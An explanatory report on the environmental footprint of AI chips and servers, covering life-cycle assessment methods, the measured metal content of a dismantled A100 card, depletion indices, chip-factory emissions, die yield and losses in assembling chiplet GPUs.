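# The Environmental Footprint of AI Chips and Servers: Raw Materials, Manufacturing, Repair, Reuse and Recycling

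## What AI hardware consists of and how its footprint is measured

The environmental footprint of AI hardware is the damage from mining the materials for AI chips and servers, making the equipment, shipping it and disposing of it. Specialists call this the embodied impact, to distinguish it from the impact of the electricity the equipment uses while running. Most of a server's embodied impact has already occurred when an operator first switches it on, and running it on clean electricity does not reduce that impact. The operator can still influence how much work the machine does before it becomes scrap and where the scrap goes.

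### From the die to the rack

The main component of an AI server is the accelerator, which consists of a processor built for AI arithmetic and the board that carries it. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. The processor is made of one or more dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Chip factories can print a die only up to a certain size, so designers now place two large dies side by side. The Rubin GPU has two compute dies with 336 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell, according to NVIDIA's 2026 description of the Vera Rubin platform.

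Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor. Each stack consists of thinned memory dies joined by vertical connections that run through the silicon. HBM capacity has grown quickly, from 40 gigabytes in the A100, NVIDIA's main accelerator for AI training from 2020, to as much as 288 in a Rubin GPU. The wiring of an ordinary circuit board is too coarse to connect HBM to a processor, so manufacturers mount both on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that holds dense wiring and usually no transistors. Some newer designs instead use small silicon bridges inside a layer of another material. The processor dies, memory and interposer together make up the package.

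The package sits on the accelerator's circuit board. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, took apart a 1.5-kilogram A100 card and sorted its parts into five groups: casing, heatsink, circuit board, power parts, and the chip with its memory. The power parts lower the voltage and raise the current, which can peak at 600 to 1,000 amperes. The heatsink, almost entirely copper, carries the heat away.

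A server usually holds eight accelerators on one baseboard, a larger circuit board with switch chips that let the accelerators exchange data. NVIDIA's HGX B200 baseboard, with eight Blackwell GPUs, weighs 32 kilograms. The rest of the server, called the host, consists of ordinary processors, their memory, storage, power supply and case.

The newest systems blur this division. The Taiwanese manufacturer GIGABYTE's rack for the Rubin generation, the *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, is 2.3 metres tall and holds 72 GPUs and 36 host processors in 18 trays, with no eight-way baseboard. It also holds nine trays of switches, four power shelves, cable cartridges and a conducting bar for 5,000 amperes. NVIDIA describes the entire rack as a single accelerator. Footprint figures "per accelerator" therefore need care, because they may refer to a 1.5-kilogram card, an eighth of a baseboard, or a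 seventy-second of a rack with all its cables and switches.

### One accelerator from mine to scrap

Making an accelerator starts with mining copper for the heatsink, tin for solder, gold for contacts and small amounts of many other metals, which refineries then bring to the purity that electronics needs. Some metals are produced only as by-products of refining others; gallium, for example, comes mostly from aluminium refining. According to NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the company asks its suppliers which smelters their gold, tantalum, tungsten and tin come from, and it now also uses an industry questionnaire that covers graphite, lithium, nickel and copper. Such surveys help exclude smelters linked to armed conflict but do not record how much metal goes into a product.

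The next step is wafer fabrication, which NVIDIA outsources. TSMC and Samsung produce the processor wafers, while SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. In a chip factory, machines deposit thin films on the wafer and etch most of each film away, over hundreds of steps that use electricity, very pure water and fluorinated gases. Much of what the factory uses therefore does not end up in the product. Other plants cut the wafers into dies and build the packages. Some units fail during fabrication and others during packaging. The yield is the share that works, and the footprint of each working unit includes a share of the footprint of the failed ones. Packaging failures waste more, because the working dies in a bad package are usually lost too.

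Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then do the final assembly and testing. Falk and colleagues assume that finished cards travel by air, because buyers want them quickly.

After some years of use, an owner can have equipment mended (repair), sell it through a dealer who tests and restores it (refurbishment), or move all or part of it to less demanding work (reuse). What remains goes to a recycler, who recovers materials, or to a dump. NVIDIA reports that it reuses its own test hardware internally, sells old laptops to a refurbisher, and sends the rest of its own equipment to a specialist recycling contractor. Customers decide what happens to the accelerators in their data centres.

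### Life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is the standard method for measuring the footprint of this chain. It adds up a product's environmental impacts over the stages of its life. The international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 set out the procedure. Analysts have to make a series of choices, and most disagreements between published figures come from one of these choices.

The system boundary determines which life cycle stages and hardware parts a footprint includes. A cradle-to-gate study covers everything from mining to the factory exit, and a cradle-to-grave study also includes use and disposal. NVIDIA reports 2,274 kilograms of CO2 equivalent (CO2e, the common unit for the warming effect of different greenhouse gases) in its 2025 carbon footprint summary for the HGX B200 baseboard. That figure is cradle-to-gate because use and disposal vary from customer to customer.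 Falk and colleagues conducted a cradle-to-grave study, but their disposal data cover only legal treatment, not informal dumping or burning.

The functional unit is the amount of service to which the impacts refer, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. NVIDIA's previous baseboard, the HGX H100, has a footprint of 1,312 kilograms, so the newer board's footprint is 73% higher per unit. NVIDIA prefers to divide by computing work, which gives a 24% reduction, from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per exaflop (a billion billion arithmetic operations). Both results hold because the new board does 2.3 times as much sixteen-bit arithmetic for 1.7 times the carbon. The footprint per exaflop is more useful to a buyer who needs a fixed amount of computing. The footprint per board matters more for the industry's total, at least as long as buyers use each gain in speed to do more computing rather than to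 order fewer boards.

The inventory is the list of everything that crosses the boundary: kilograms of copper, kilowatt-hours, litres of water, gases released. The analyst then multiplies each entry by a factor that expresses its contribution to an impact category. Falk and colleagues use the European Union's set of sixteen:

- climate change, ozone depletion, particulate matter, ionising radiation, smog formation and acidification;
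- over-fertilisation (eutrophication) of land, of fresh water and of the sea;
- human toxicity (cancer and non-cancer, as separate categories) and toxicity to freshwater life;
- use of land, of water, of fossil fuels, and of minerals and metals.

A study that reports only CO2e has filled in one of the sixteen.

Two further choices affect how studies account for reuse and recycling. The first is whether a study is attributional or consequential. Most hardware studies, including that of Falk and colleagues, are attributional, meaning that they assign existing impacts to a product. A consequential study estimates how total impacts would change if someone acted differently, for example by keeping a server for two more years. An attributional figure for a new accelerator is therefore only a rough upper limit on what a refurbished one saves, because the saving occurs only if someone then doesn't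 buy a new one. The second choice is whether to give credit for recovered material. Falk and colleagues give none, on the principle that recycling does not undo past mining. Another analyst could give credit for the virgin metal that scrap replaces, which would lower the accelerator's calculated footprint.

Inventories also differ in where their data come from. Primary data are measurements of the actual product or its factory, and secondary data are typical values from a commercial database. Almost all studies use both. To find out what is in the card, Falk and colleagues dissolved the packaging of smaller chips in hot sulphuric acid, measured the dies with a caliper and analysed the ground-up parts for their metal content. For the impact of making a square centimetre of die, they relied on a database whose licence does not allow them to publish the values. They also had to guess how much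 of each element the factories lose, assuming smaller losses for expensive metals.

NVIDIA, by contrast, has access to its suppliers. Its summary uses supplier data for parts that make up over 90% of the baseboard's weight, and fills in the rest from databases and a public chip-factory model by the Belgian research institute imec. Weight is a poor measure of how much of the footprint the supplier data covers, because memory weighs little but causes 49% of the footprint. The list of components with supplier data includes processors, cooling parts, circuit boards and "key ICs" but does not mention memory. The source of the data matters more for some impact categories than for others. In the A100 study, using the measured composition changed the carbon estimate only modestly but raised the result for minerals and metals by 33%.

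Few researchers have tried any of this for AI hardware. In *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), Lambert and Luccioni reviewed 61 works on AI's environmental impacts from 2019 to 2025 and sorted them by eight stages in the life of an AI system. Twenty works cover hardware manufacturing and eight cover end of life, compared with 31 for model training and 36 for model use. Most estimate CO2e from rough proxies, such as computing hours multiplied by a standard emission factor, and fewer than a fifth report water. The sorting took some judgement, and a work could count under several stages, but the gap between eight works on end of life and 36 on use is too wide to result from how they were sorted.

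### Spreading the embodied impact over use

Hardware outlives the tasks it performs, so analysts need a rule for charging each task with its share of the embodied impact. Falk and colleagues use the simplest one, division by hours of use:

impact per hour = total embodied impact / (lifetime hours × share of time in use)

An accelerator counts as "in use" while the operator has allocated it to a job, regardless of how hard the chip works. The estimated total for one A100 is 141 kilograms of CO2e, including air freight and disposal. If the chip serves for three years without idle time, or 26,280 hours, this comes to about 5.4 grams per hour. Training the language model BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU hours, so its share of the hardware footprint is about 5.8 tonnes of CO2e.

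If the same accelerator lasts six years but works only half the time, its lifetime doubles to 52,560 hours and the share in use falls to 0.5. Their product is still 26,280 hours, so the embodied impact is still 5.4 grams per hour. A longer life reduces this hourly impact only to the extent that it adds hours of work. With six years and 85% use, the figures in an earlier study of BLOOM, the impact drops to about 3 grams per hour.

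Electricity use does not cancel out in the same way. Falk and colleagues put the idle draw of an A100 at 85 watts, or about 2,230 kilowatt-hours over the 26,280 idle hours of the six-year case. Even on the low-carbon French grid, at the 90 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour that they use, this adds roughly 200 kilograms of CO2e, more than was emitted in making the card. The formula also omits spare parts fitted during a longer life, which would increase the numerator, and the fact that an accelerator from 2020 delivers far less computing per hour than one from 2026. This difference in performance is the main argument for early replacement.

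### Counting metals

Carbon has an obvious common unit, and metals do not. The usual answer in LCA is the abiotic depletion potential (ADP), which weights each kilogram of an element by how fast people extract it and how much of it exists. For an element *i*, with antimony (Sb) as the reference:

ADP(i) = [E(i) / R(i)²] / [E(Sb) / R(Sb)²]

E is the yearly extraction and R the reserve, both in kilograms. A product's score is the kilograms of each element extracted times that element's ADP, summed over all elements and expressed in kilograms of antimony equivalent. *The Abiotic Depletion Potential* (van Oers and Guinée, 2016) explains that antimony was an arbitrary choice, made because it was the first element in the alphabet with complete data.

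The choice of R is contentious. Mining companies' reserves, the ore they can extract at a profit today, shift with prices and technology. van Oers and Guinée prefer the total amount in the Earth's crust, which is stable but includes vast quantities that nobody will ever mine. They concede that no measurement can show which choice is correct. The assumed mass of the crust cancels out because the index is a ratio. An ADP therefore depends only on relative extraction and the square of relative abundance.

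The squaring makes the index sensitive to revisions in the geological data, as the update by van Oers, Guinée and Heijungs (2019) in *Abiotic resource depletion potentials (ADPs) for elements revisited* shows. They recommend using cumulative instead of yearly extraction, since depletion builds up over time.

| Element | ADP, older set (1999 extraction) | ADP, cumulative extraction 1970–2015 |
|---|---|---|
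| Aluminium | 0.0000000011 | 0.000000025 |
| Gallium | 0.00000015 | 0.00000042 |
| Tantalum | 0.000041 | 0.0013 |
| Copper | 0.0014 | 0.021 |
| Tin | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Silver | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Palladium | 0.57 | 970 |
| Gold | 52 | 1,400 |

Under the newer values, one gram of gold counts as much as 67 kilograms of copper. Palladium's factor rose about 1,700-fold, far more than any change in mining could explain, so scores based on the older and newer values are not comparable. The index also counts metal as depleted once it is mined, even if a recycler recovers it ten years later. Van Oers and Guinée have proposed counting metal lost from the economy instead, but when they wrote, nobody had calculated the factors needed.

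ADP measures only geological depletion. Gallium ranks near the bottom of the table because the crust holds a great deal of it and refineries produce little. If its main producers stopped exporting, chipmakers would face shortages, but gallium's ADP would not rise. It might even fall if calculated from yearly extraction data, because E would shrink. The risk of a supply cut belongs to a separate concept, criticality, which van Oers and Guinée want to keep out of LCA because it depends on politics and economics as well as geology.

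Evidence on the footprint of AI hardware comes from several kinds of work that cover different things. Researchers can dismantle a device to weigh and analyse its contents, but this does not show how much material and energy its factories used. Models and measurements of chip factories provide that information per wafer, and life-cycle assessments combine the two into a figure per device. Company reports and sales figures give total emissions and units shipped. Trade statistics and mine reports record where the metals come from and how extraction affects the areas around the mines. Waste forecasts are calculated from sales and assumed lifetimes, with little direct observation. Operators' records of failures and repairs show how long machines last in practice, and trials of used equipment test whether old parts are still useful. Recycling data show how much metal is recovered in the laboratory,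 at a working plant, and from the equipment that collectors actually receive.

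## Hardware taken apart: the materials in an accelerator and a server

NVIDIA does not publish a parts list for its accelerators, so researchers have to take one apart to learn what it contains. A group led from the University of Bonn did this with the A100. Its measurements were first used in the life-cycle assessment *More than Carbon*. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) then published the laboratory procedure and the full list of elements, and used the list to estimate how much metal training a large AI model uses up.

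### The contents of one A100

Cloud providers donated broken cards. The team analysed four of the five groups of parts, leaving out the casing because heating would have burned most of it away. They broke each group into pieces smaller than 10 centimetres, heated the pieces to 500°C for two hours to remove the plastics, and ground the residue to powder in two mills. Between steps, they repeatedly split the material at random and kept only part of it, until they had 1.2 grams for each acid treatment.

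No single acid mixture dissolves everything in a circuit board, so they used three:

- nitric acid with hydrogen peroxide, mainly to measure silver;
- aqua regia (nitric and hydrochloric acid) with hydrogen peroxide, followed by more nitric acid, for most other metals;
- tetrafluoroboric acid with nitric acid, for elements that resist the other two, such as silicon, tantalum and gallium.

Each treatment took an hour, at up to 240°C and 60 bar. The team removed the solids in a centrifuge and analyzed the liquid by plasma emission spectroscopy. This method feeds the liquid into a plasma, a gas so hot that the atoms in it give off light. Each element emits its own set of wavelengths, and their brightness shows how much of it is present. A quick scan identified the metals, with an error below 10%, and a slower measurement against calibration curves gave the amounts.

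The result was 32 elements. The table shows the main ones and the precious metals, in grams.

| Element | Heatsink | Board | Chip and memory | Power modules | Whole card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,300 | 69 | 0.08 | 6.0 | 1,374 |
| Iron | 1.6 | 42 | 0.002 | 2.2 | 45.5 |
| Tin | 9.2 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 20.3 |
| Silicon | 0 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 13.4 |
| Nickel | 8.6 | 2.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 11.1 |
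| Aluminium | 1.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Chromium | 0.06 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.001 | 5.7 |
| Lead | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Silver | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.55 |
| Palladium | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Platinum | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.057 |
| Gold | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.043 |

The heatsink is 98% copper and makes up almost 90% of the card's weight. The board is 47% copper and 28% iron, with some silicon, tin and calcium. The power modules are about half copper and a fifth iron, followed by manganese at 6.6% (the paper's text has "magnesium", which does not match its table). The chip is 41% chromium, 29% silicon and 17% tin, and the paper does not explain the chromium.

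Some of these masses must be a little too high. The 32 elements add up to about 1,497 grams, while *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same project for the French environment agency ADEME, gives the weight of the whole card as 1,509 grams. That leaves 12 grams for the board's resin, all the plastic and the oxygen in metal oxides. This is too little, because the power modules alone weigh at least 20 grams and the laboratory found only 11 grams of elements in them, so they account for at least 9 of the 12 grams. The error is most likely in the heatsink, which is much heavier than everything else.

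The gold figure is less reliable. Most of the card's gold is listed under the heatsink, although the gold-plated pins and connectors are on the board. The heatsink reading works out at about 22 milligrams per kilogram, which the team measured in 1.2-gram portions and scaled up a thousandfold. An error of one third in that reading would equal all the gold on the board.

Errors in the trace metal amounts matter because the depletion index from the previous section weights metals by rarity. With the newer factors of van Oers, Guinée and Heijungs, the card's 1.37 kilograms of copper score about 0.03 kilograms of antimony equivalent, its 0.043 grams of gold score 0.06, and its 0.2 grams of palladium score 0.19. The palladium therefore scores more than six times as high as the copper, even though copper makes up most of the card's weight.

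The list is also incomplete. The third acid mixture was meant to extract tantalum and gallium, but neither is among the 32 elements. *Dismantle and Dissolve, (Re)build, Remix* (Khalatbari, 2026) describes taking ordinary graphics cards apart with a screwdriver, a heat gun and household chemicals, and reports that their capacitors contain tantalum that nobody can extract without industrial equipment. The A100 may have no tantalum capacitors, or the method may have missed them. The life-cycle model built on the A100 teardown includes 46 elements, 14 more than the published table.

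The A100's processor die measures 826 square millimetres, according to NVIDIA, barely more than the 815 of its predecessor, the V100. *From FLOPs to Footprints*, by Falk and colleagues, reports 1,353 square millimetres of silicon for the A100 and contrasts this with the V100's 815 as a sign that chips are growing, but the A100 figure also includes the outlines of six memory stacks. Even 1,353 is too low as a count of the silicon manufactured for the card, because each memory stack contains several dies and the figure includes only one outline per stack.

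### What "90% heavy metals" means

The abstract of *From FLOPs to Footprints* describes AI hardware as "approximately 90% heavy metals", a term with no fixed definition. Some writers use it for any dense metal, which would include iron and tin and bring the share to about 98%. Others use it only for poisonous metals, in which case the share depends on whether copper is counted as one.

Falk and colleagues classify eleven elements, including copper, as toxic in themselves or hazardous as vapour or dust during mining and processing. These elements make up 93% of the card, and copper alone makes up 91%. The other ten together weigh less than 19 grams, or 1.25% of the card, and most of that is nickel and chromium. Lead, arsenic, cadmium, beryllium and thallium together weigh about three quarters of a gram.

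So the phrase is accurate, but it mostly describes the heatsink. Solid copper does not poison the people who install it, but copper does harm when it dissolves in rivers or reaches people as dust and fumes, which happens at mines and smelters and where people burn or acid-strip scrap. It is also far less toxic per gram than the metals that "heavy metal" brings to mind. Falk and colleagues quote World Health Organization drinking-water limits of 2,000 micrograms per litre for copper and 10 each for lead and arsenic. The combined weight of copper and arsenic is therefore a poor measure of danger.

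Still, the large amount of copper partly offsets its lower toxicity. Dividing each metal's mass by its quoted drinking-water limit gives copper a value about ten times that of lead and two and a half times that of chromium. This index is rough because it treats all the metal as if it dissolved in drinking water, but it agrees with the life-cycle assessment of the same card, in which Falk and colleagues trace 91% of manufacturing's cancer-related toxicity to the heatsink. The toxicity claim is best understood as being about copper mining and refining.

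The same passage lists mercury among the card's metals, but the table does not include it. The method could hardly have detected any, because mercury boils at 357°C and the samples had already been heated at 500°C for two hours.

### From a training run to kilograms of metal

To connect metal with computing, Falk and colleagues work out how many A100s a training run would wear out. They imagine one card doing the whole job until it fails, then a second card taking over, and so on:

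cards = (6 × N × D) / (peak operations per year × lifetime in years × efficiency)

N is the number of model parameters active at any one time, D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and 6 is the usual estimate of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 9.8 × 10²¹ a year. Efficiency is the share of this peak used to train the model, and published values range from about 20% to 60%. The rest is lost while cards wait for data or for each other.

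OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, so Falk and colleagues use figures from an outside analysis, 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which give 1.73 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula then gives 8,800 cards for a one-year lifetime and 20% efficiency, and 1,174 for three years and 50%. The 7.5-fold range comes entirely from these two assumptions, a factor of 3 for lifetime and 2.5 for efficiency.

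The next table shows the number of cards multiplied by the composition of one card. The last column covers the ten metals other than copper that Falk and colleagues mark as hazardous.

| Scenario for GPT-4 | Cards | Copper | Other marked metals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, 20% efficiency | 8,800 | 12.1 tonnes | 165 kg |
| 1 year, 35% efficiency | 5,029 | 6.9 tonnes | 94 kg |
| Leaked GPU-hours, 3 years | 2,170 | 3.0 tonnes | 41 kg |
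| 3 years, 35% efficiency | 1,676 | 2.3 tonnes | 31 kg |
| 3 years, 50% efficiency | 1,174 | 1.6 tonnes | 22 kg |
| 5 years, 60% efficiency | 587 | 0.8 tonnes | 11 kg |

The paper's best-known number, "up to 7 tons of toxic elements", comes from the second row. That row assumes a one-year life and the 35% efficiency reported for GPT-4, which gives 5,029 cards containing 7,003 kilograms of these elements. The abstract gives the number next to a range of 1,174 to 8,800 cards, as if it corresponded to 8,800, but that many cards would contain over 12 tonnes. Almost 99% of either total is copper. The abstract also pairs a saving of "up to 93%" with an increase in lifetime from one to three years, but 93% requires five years. Three years at 60% efficiency would save 89%.

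The closest thing to an independent check on the card count comes from leaked, unofficial reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, or 54 to 60 million GPU-hours. Falk and colleagues use 57 million in their life-cycle assessment. At three years of non-stop work per card, this equals about 2,170 card lifetimes, 29% more than the formula gives for three years at 35% efficiency. The leaked figures are not consistent with each other, since 57 million hours and 1.73 × 10²⁵ operations imply an efficiency of 27%. Still, a 29% gap is decent agreement for estimates built on leaks, and it puts the metal attributable to the training run nearer 3 tonnes than 7.

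The lower figure also depends on the three-year life. With a one-year life, the leaked hours would correspond to about 6,500 cards and 9 tonnes of copper, but a year seems too short. Lees-Perasso and colleagues report that the A100, which went on sale in 2020, was still in use when they wrote in 2026. A training run also occupies more metal than it uses up. The 25,000 cards contained about 34 tonnes of copper, and nearly all of them were fit for other work when the run ended.

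The size of the model adds more uncertainty than either lifetime or efficiency. Falk and colleagues list five possible designs for GPT-4, with between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but calculate the kilograms of material for only one. Using the smallest design would divide all the numbers in the table by 13, and using the largest would double them.

They also argue that newer models use much more hardware for small gains. By their count, GPT-4 needed 31.5 times as many cards as GPT-3.5, and scored 61% higher on a mathematics test and 39% higher on a programming test, with modest gains on others. The hardware ratio rests on guesses about both models. The tests also measure improvement poorly, because a model that already answers most questions correctly cannot raise its score by much. The paper also asks whether the tests are saturated. The figures for kilograms per card do not depend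 on this argument.

All these totals count only the metal in the finished card, so "extraction" in *From FLOPs to Footprints* means the amount that ends up in the product, which is less than the amount mined. The totals leave out ore and waste rock at the mine, metal lost in refining, and material that chip factories and board makers discard. In the ADEME report, Lees-Perasso and colleagues put the manufacturing losses at 0, 5 or 30%, depending on the metal.

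### Newer cards and the rest of the server

The A100 is only one model, and it is several generations old. Lees-Perasso and colleagues took apart eight cards for the ADEME report, which is available in English as *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*. The most recent design is the GH200 of 2023, which joins an H100 processor to an ordinary processor called Grace on one board. They ran the same element analysis on the GH200's casing, board, H100 chip, Grace chip and connectors, and on a chassis that holds four GH200s. They did not assess its cooling system, the part that contains 95% of the copper in the A100, so totals for the two cards are not comparable. The report also lists the chassis at 1.509 kilograms, the same weight as the A100, which must be an error.

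Among the other cards, the A100 with a standard plug-in connector weighs 1.28 kilograms, the older P100 0.98, and the small L4 0.17. The report describes graphics-card heatsinks in general as aluminium and copper, so the A100's proportions may not hold for other cards.

Researchers still use them elsewhere because they have nothing better. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the production impacts of 174 NVIDIA workstation cards released from 2013 to 2024. Most card weights were undocumented, so they assigned every card the same impact for casing, heatsink and board, adapted from the A100. They found that metal depletion per card stayed roughly constant over the period, but their method guarantees this result. For an A100, the fixed impact is 0.00605 kilograms of antimony equivalent, while the processor and memory,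 the only parts that vary, add about 0.000007. The finding is therefore not evidence that cards have stopped getting heavier.

*Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) relies on ADEME's calculator, which assumes by default that the heatsink is 53% of a card's weight. For the A100, that would be about 800 grams, but the Bonn group found 1,326 grams of elements in the A100's heatsink.

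The evidence on parts other than the accelerator is thinner still. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) finds that, in servers with eight GPUs, parts other than the GPUs and main processors take by far the most resources to build. One memory module has about a fifth of the impact of a GPU, but each server has 32 modules, so the host's memory has about as much impact as six GPUs. This comparison tends to overstate the host's share, because the figures for ordinary parts include fossil fuels, while those taken from ADEME include only metals and minerals. The values are also modelled rather than measured from a dismantled server. Even so, an estimate based on accelerators alone, like the one for GPT-4, probably misses a large part of the metal in the training servers.

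## Chip-factory models and measurements: energy, gases, water and chemicals

Researchers use models of chip factories to estimate how much electricity, water, gas and solvent a factory uses to make an accelerator's chips, because dismantling the accelerator does not reveal these amounts. Chipmakers publish totals for their sites, which provide a rough check on the models.

### What happens to a wafer

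A processor starts as a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Making circuits on it takes more than 1,000 steps and about 300 chemicals, according to the literature review *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). Most of these steps belong to four operations that the factory repeats for each layer.

In deposition, a machine covers the wafer with a thin film of metal or insulator, often by letting gases react on its surface. Some recipes use nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. The film also builds up on the machine's walls, and factories clean it off with nitrogen trifluoride, a far stronger one.

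Lithography involves coating the film with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist, projecting the circuit pattern onto it, and washing part of the resist away with a liquid developer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which takes a lot of power to produce. In *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024) at the research institute imec calculated that electricity causes 89% of the emissions from an EUV machine.

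Etching machines turn gases such as carbon tetrafluoride into a plasma that removes the film wherever no resist protects it, but some of the gas passes through unchanged. Fluorinated gases trap thousands of times as much heat per kilogram as carbon dioxide, and Schön and colleagues estimate that they account for up to 80 to 90% of a factory's direct emissions.

Between these steps the factory cleans the wafer with acids, hydrogen peroxide and isopropyl alcohol, and rinses it with ultrapure water, which it must purify on site. In a simulation of a 2-nanometre process (a generation name that no longer matches the size of anything on the chip), imec (2025) attributed about half of all chemical use to these wet steps.

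Systems outside the processing machines, such as cooling and water treatment, use 40 to 50% of a chip factory's electricity, according to *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025).

### Emissions per square centimetre

Many estimates of a chip's carbon footprint use a formula that Gupta, Elgamal and colleagues (2022), in *ACT*, published to help computer designers compare options:

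emissions per cm² = (grid carbon intensity × energy per cm² + process gases per cm² + materials per cm²) / yield

Grid carbon intensity is the CO2e released for each kilowatt-hour the factory buys. The terms for gases and materials are already in kilograms of CO2e. Dividing by the yield accounts for failed dies, and multiplying by the die's area gives the footprint of one die. Gupta and colleagues give 0.8 to 3.5 kilowatt-hours for energy, 0.1 to 0.5 kilograms for gases and about 0.5 kilograms for materials. They describe the result as a lower bound because it leaves out the emissions from building the factory and its machines.

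Designers still use the formula. Lee, Lewis and colleagues (2026) added newer processor data in *Architecture Carbon Tool v3* and recommend the tool for quick comparisons, not audits. They kept the original per-gigabyte figures for memory, which is a weakness for AI hardware because memory causes about half of an accelerator's manufacturing emissions.

The newer processor data come from imec.netzero, imec's model of a virtual factory. imec's researchers list the steps in the recipe for a type of chip, assign each step a machine with known power, gas and water use, and add the cooling, gas treatment and other systems that serve the whole factory. They then convert these inputs into environmental impacts. This bottom-up method lets them find the steps that cause most of the damage and estimate the impacts of processes not yet in production. According to imec's *The need for bottom-up life-cycle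 assessment*, chipmakers usually work from the top down, dividing a site's yearly purchases of electricity, water and chemicals by its output.

Some of the data in imec's virtual factory come from its own factory. Chipmakers help to compare the results with their own totals, and the partners include TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, according to Tech Design Forum's *Imec makes virtual fab public for green analysis* (2023). The model therefore uses data that outsiders lack, but the companies under study help to calibrate it. imec warns that the virtual factory does not represent any specific manufacturer.

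Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin used the model to calculate the footprint of one 3-nanometre wafer in three situations. The table shows their percentages converted into kilograms of CO2e.

| Factory | Direct emissions | Electricity | Materials and waste | Total per wafer | Total per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas treatment, average electricity | 640 | 1,030 | 270 | 1,941 | 2.7 |
| Gas treatment, average electricity | 130 | 1,020 | 270 | 1,420 | 2.0 |
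| Gas treatment, French electricity | 125 | 120 | 275 | 522 | 0.7 |

Gas treatment, which the industry calls abatement, burns or breaks down the exhaust gases before they leave the building, lowering the total by 27%. Low-carbon electricity then removes almost two thirds of what remains. The largest item left is the supply of materials, which a chipmaker has less control over.

The middle row implies about 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, or 2.8 per square centimetre, within the range Gupta and colleagues gave. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they took their energy data from an earlier imec study.

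### Yield

A larger die fits on the wafer fewer times and is more likely to contain a defect. A common way to estimate the yield is Murphy's formula, in which A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre:

yield = [(1 − e^(−A × D)) / (A × D)]²

For a die of 8.14 square centimetres, the size of NVIDIA's H100 processor, and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, A × D is 0.814 and the yield is about 47%. A die a quarter that size has a yield of about 82%. At 2.0 kilograms of CO2e per square centimetre before yield losses, making one working large die emits about 35 kilograms, and making four working small dies with the same total area emits about 20.

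The round shape of the wafer widens the gap. By the usual geometric estimate, a wafer fits about 63 large dies or about 300 small ones, and 300 small dies have the same area as 75 large ones. Dividing the whole wafer's emissions by the number of working dies gives 48 kilograms for a large die and 23 kilograms for four small ones. The standard formula does not capture this difference because it includes only the area of the die, not the unusable edge of the wafer.

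Chipmakers recover part of the loss by selling partly defective dies. The H100 processor has 144 groups of computing cores, and NVIDIA sells it with at most 132 switched on, so a defect in one group need not ruin the die. If defects fall at random, about 44% of dies of this size have none and about 80% have no more than one. Selling every die with at most one defect would bring the yield close to that of the small dies. But some defects hit essential parts, and the real share of saleable dies is a trade secret. Footprint estimates that use Murphy's formula without correcting for the sale of partly defective dies are probably too high for large processors.

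### Assembly losses in a GPU made of small dies

Dividing a processor into small dies raises the yield of each die, but manufacturers must then join the dies, and some of the joints fail. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses imec's model to study this trade-off. Its starting design resembles AMD's MI300X, a GPU with eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that handle data traffic. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with twelve memory dies on a base die, sit beside these, and everything rests on a silicon interposer.

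Memory dies account for 53% of this GPU's embodied emissions and logic dies for 28%. NVIDIA reports a similar memory share, 49%, for a whole baseboard.

Watson and colleagues then compared two ways of doubling the compute dies and memory. One design places everything side by side on an interposer twice as large. The other stacks a second layer of compute dies on the first and uses taller memory stacks, so the package grows by only a quarter. Embodied emissions rise by 141% for the side-by-side design and by 89% for the stacked one.

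The side-by-side design does worse largely because it needs more parts. It has eight data-traffic dies instead of the stacked design's four, a 60% larger interposer, and more separate pieces on that interposer. Assembly losses widen the gap. The imec researchers assume that each attachment succeeds 99% of the time. A memory stack requires 13 attachments, so 88% of stacks work (0.99¹³). The finished GPU has twelve pieces on its interposer, so 89% of packages work (0.99¹²). Factories test dies and stacks before mounting them, but a failed package still wastes all its memory.

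| | Original GPU | Doubled side by side | Doubled by stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the interposer | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Interposers that work | 65% | 44% | 59% |
| Packages that work | 89% | 79% | 85% |
| Extra emissions due to failed packages | 13% | 27% | 18% |
| Embodied emissions | 100 | 241 | 189 |
| Embodied emissions per unit of peak computing | 100 | 120 | 94 |

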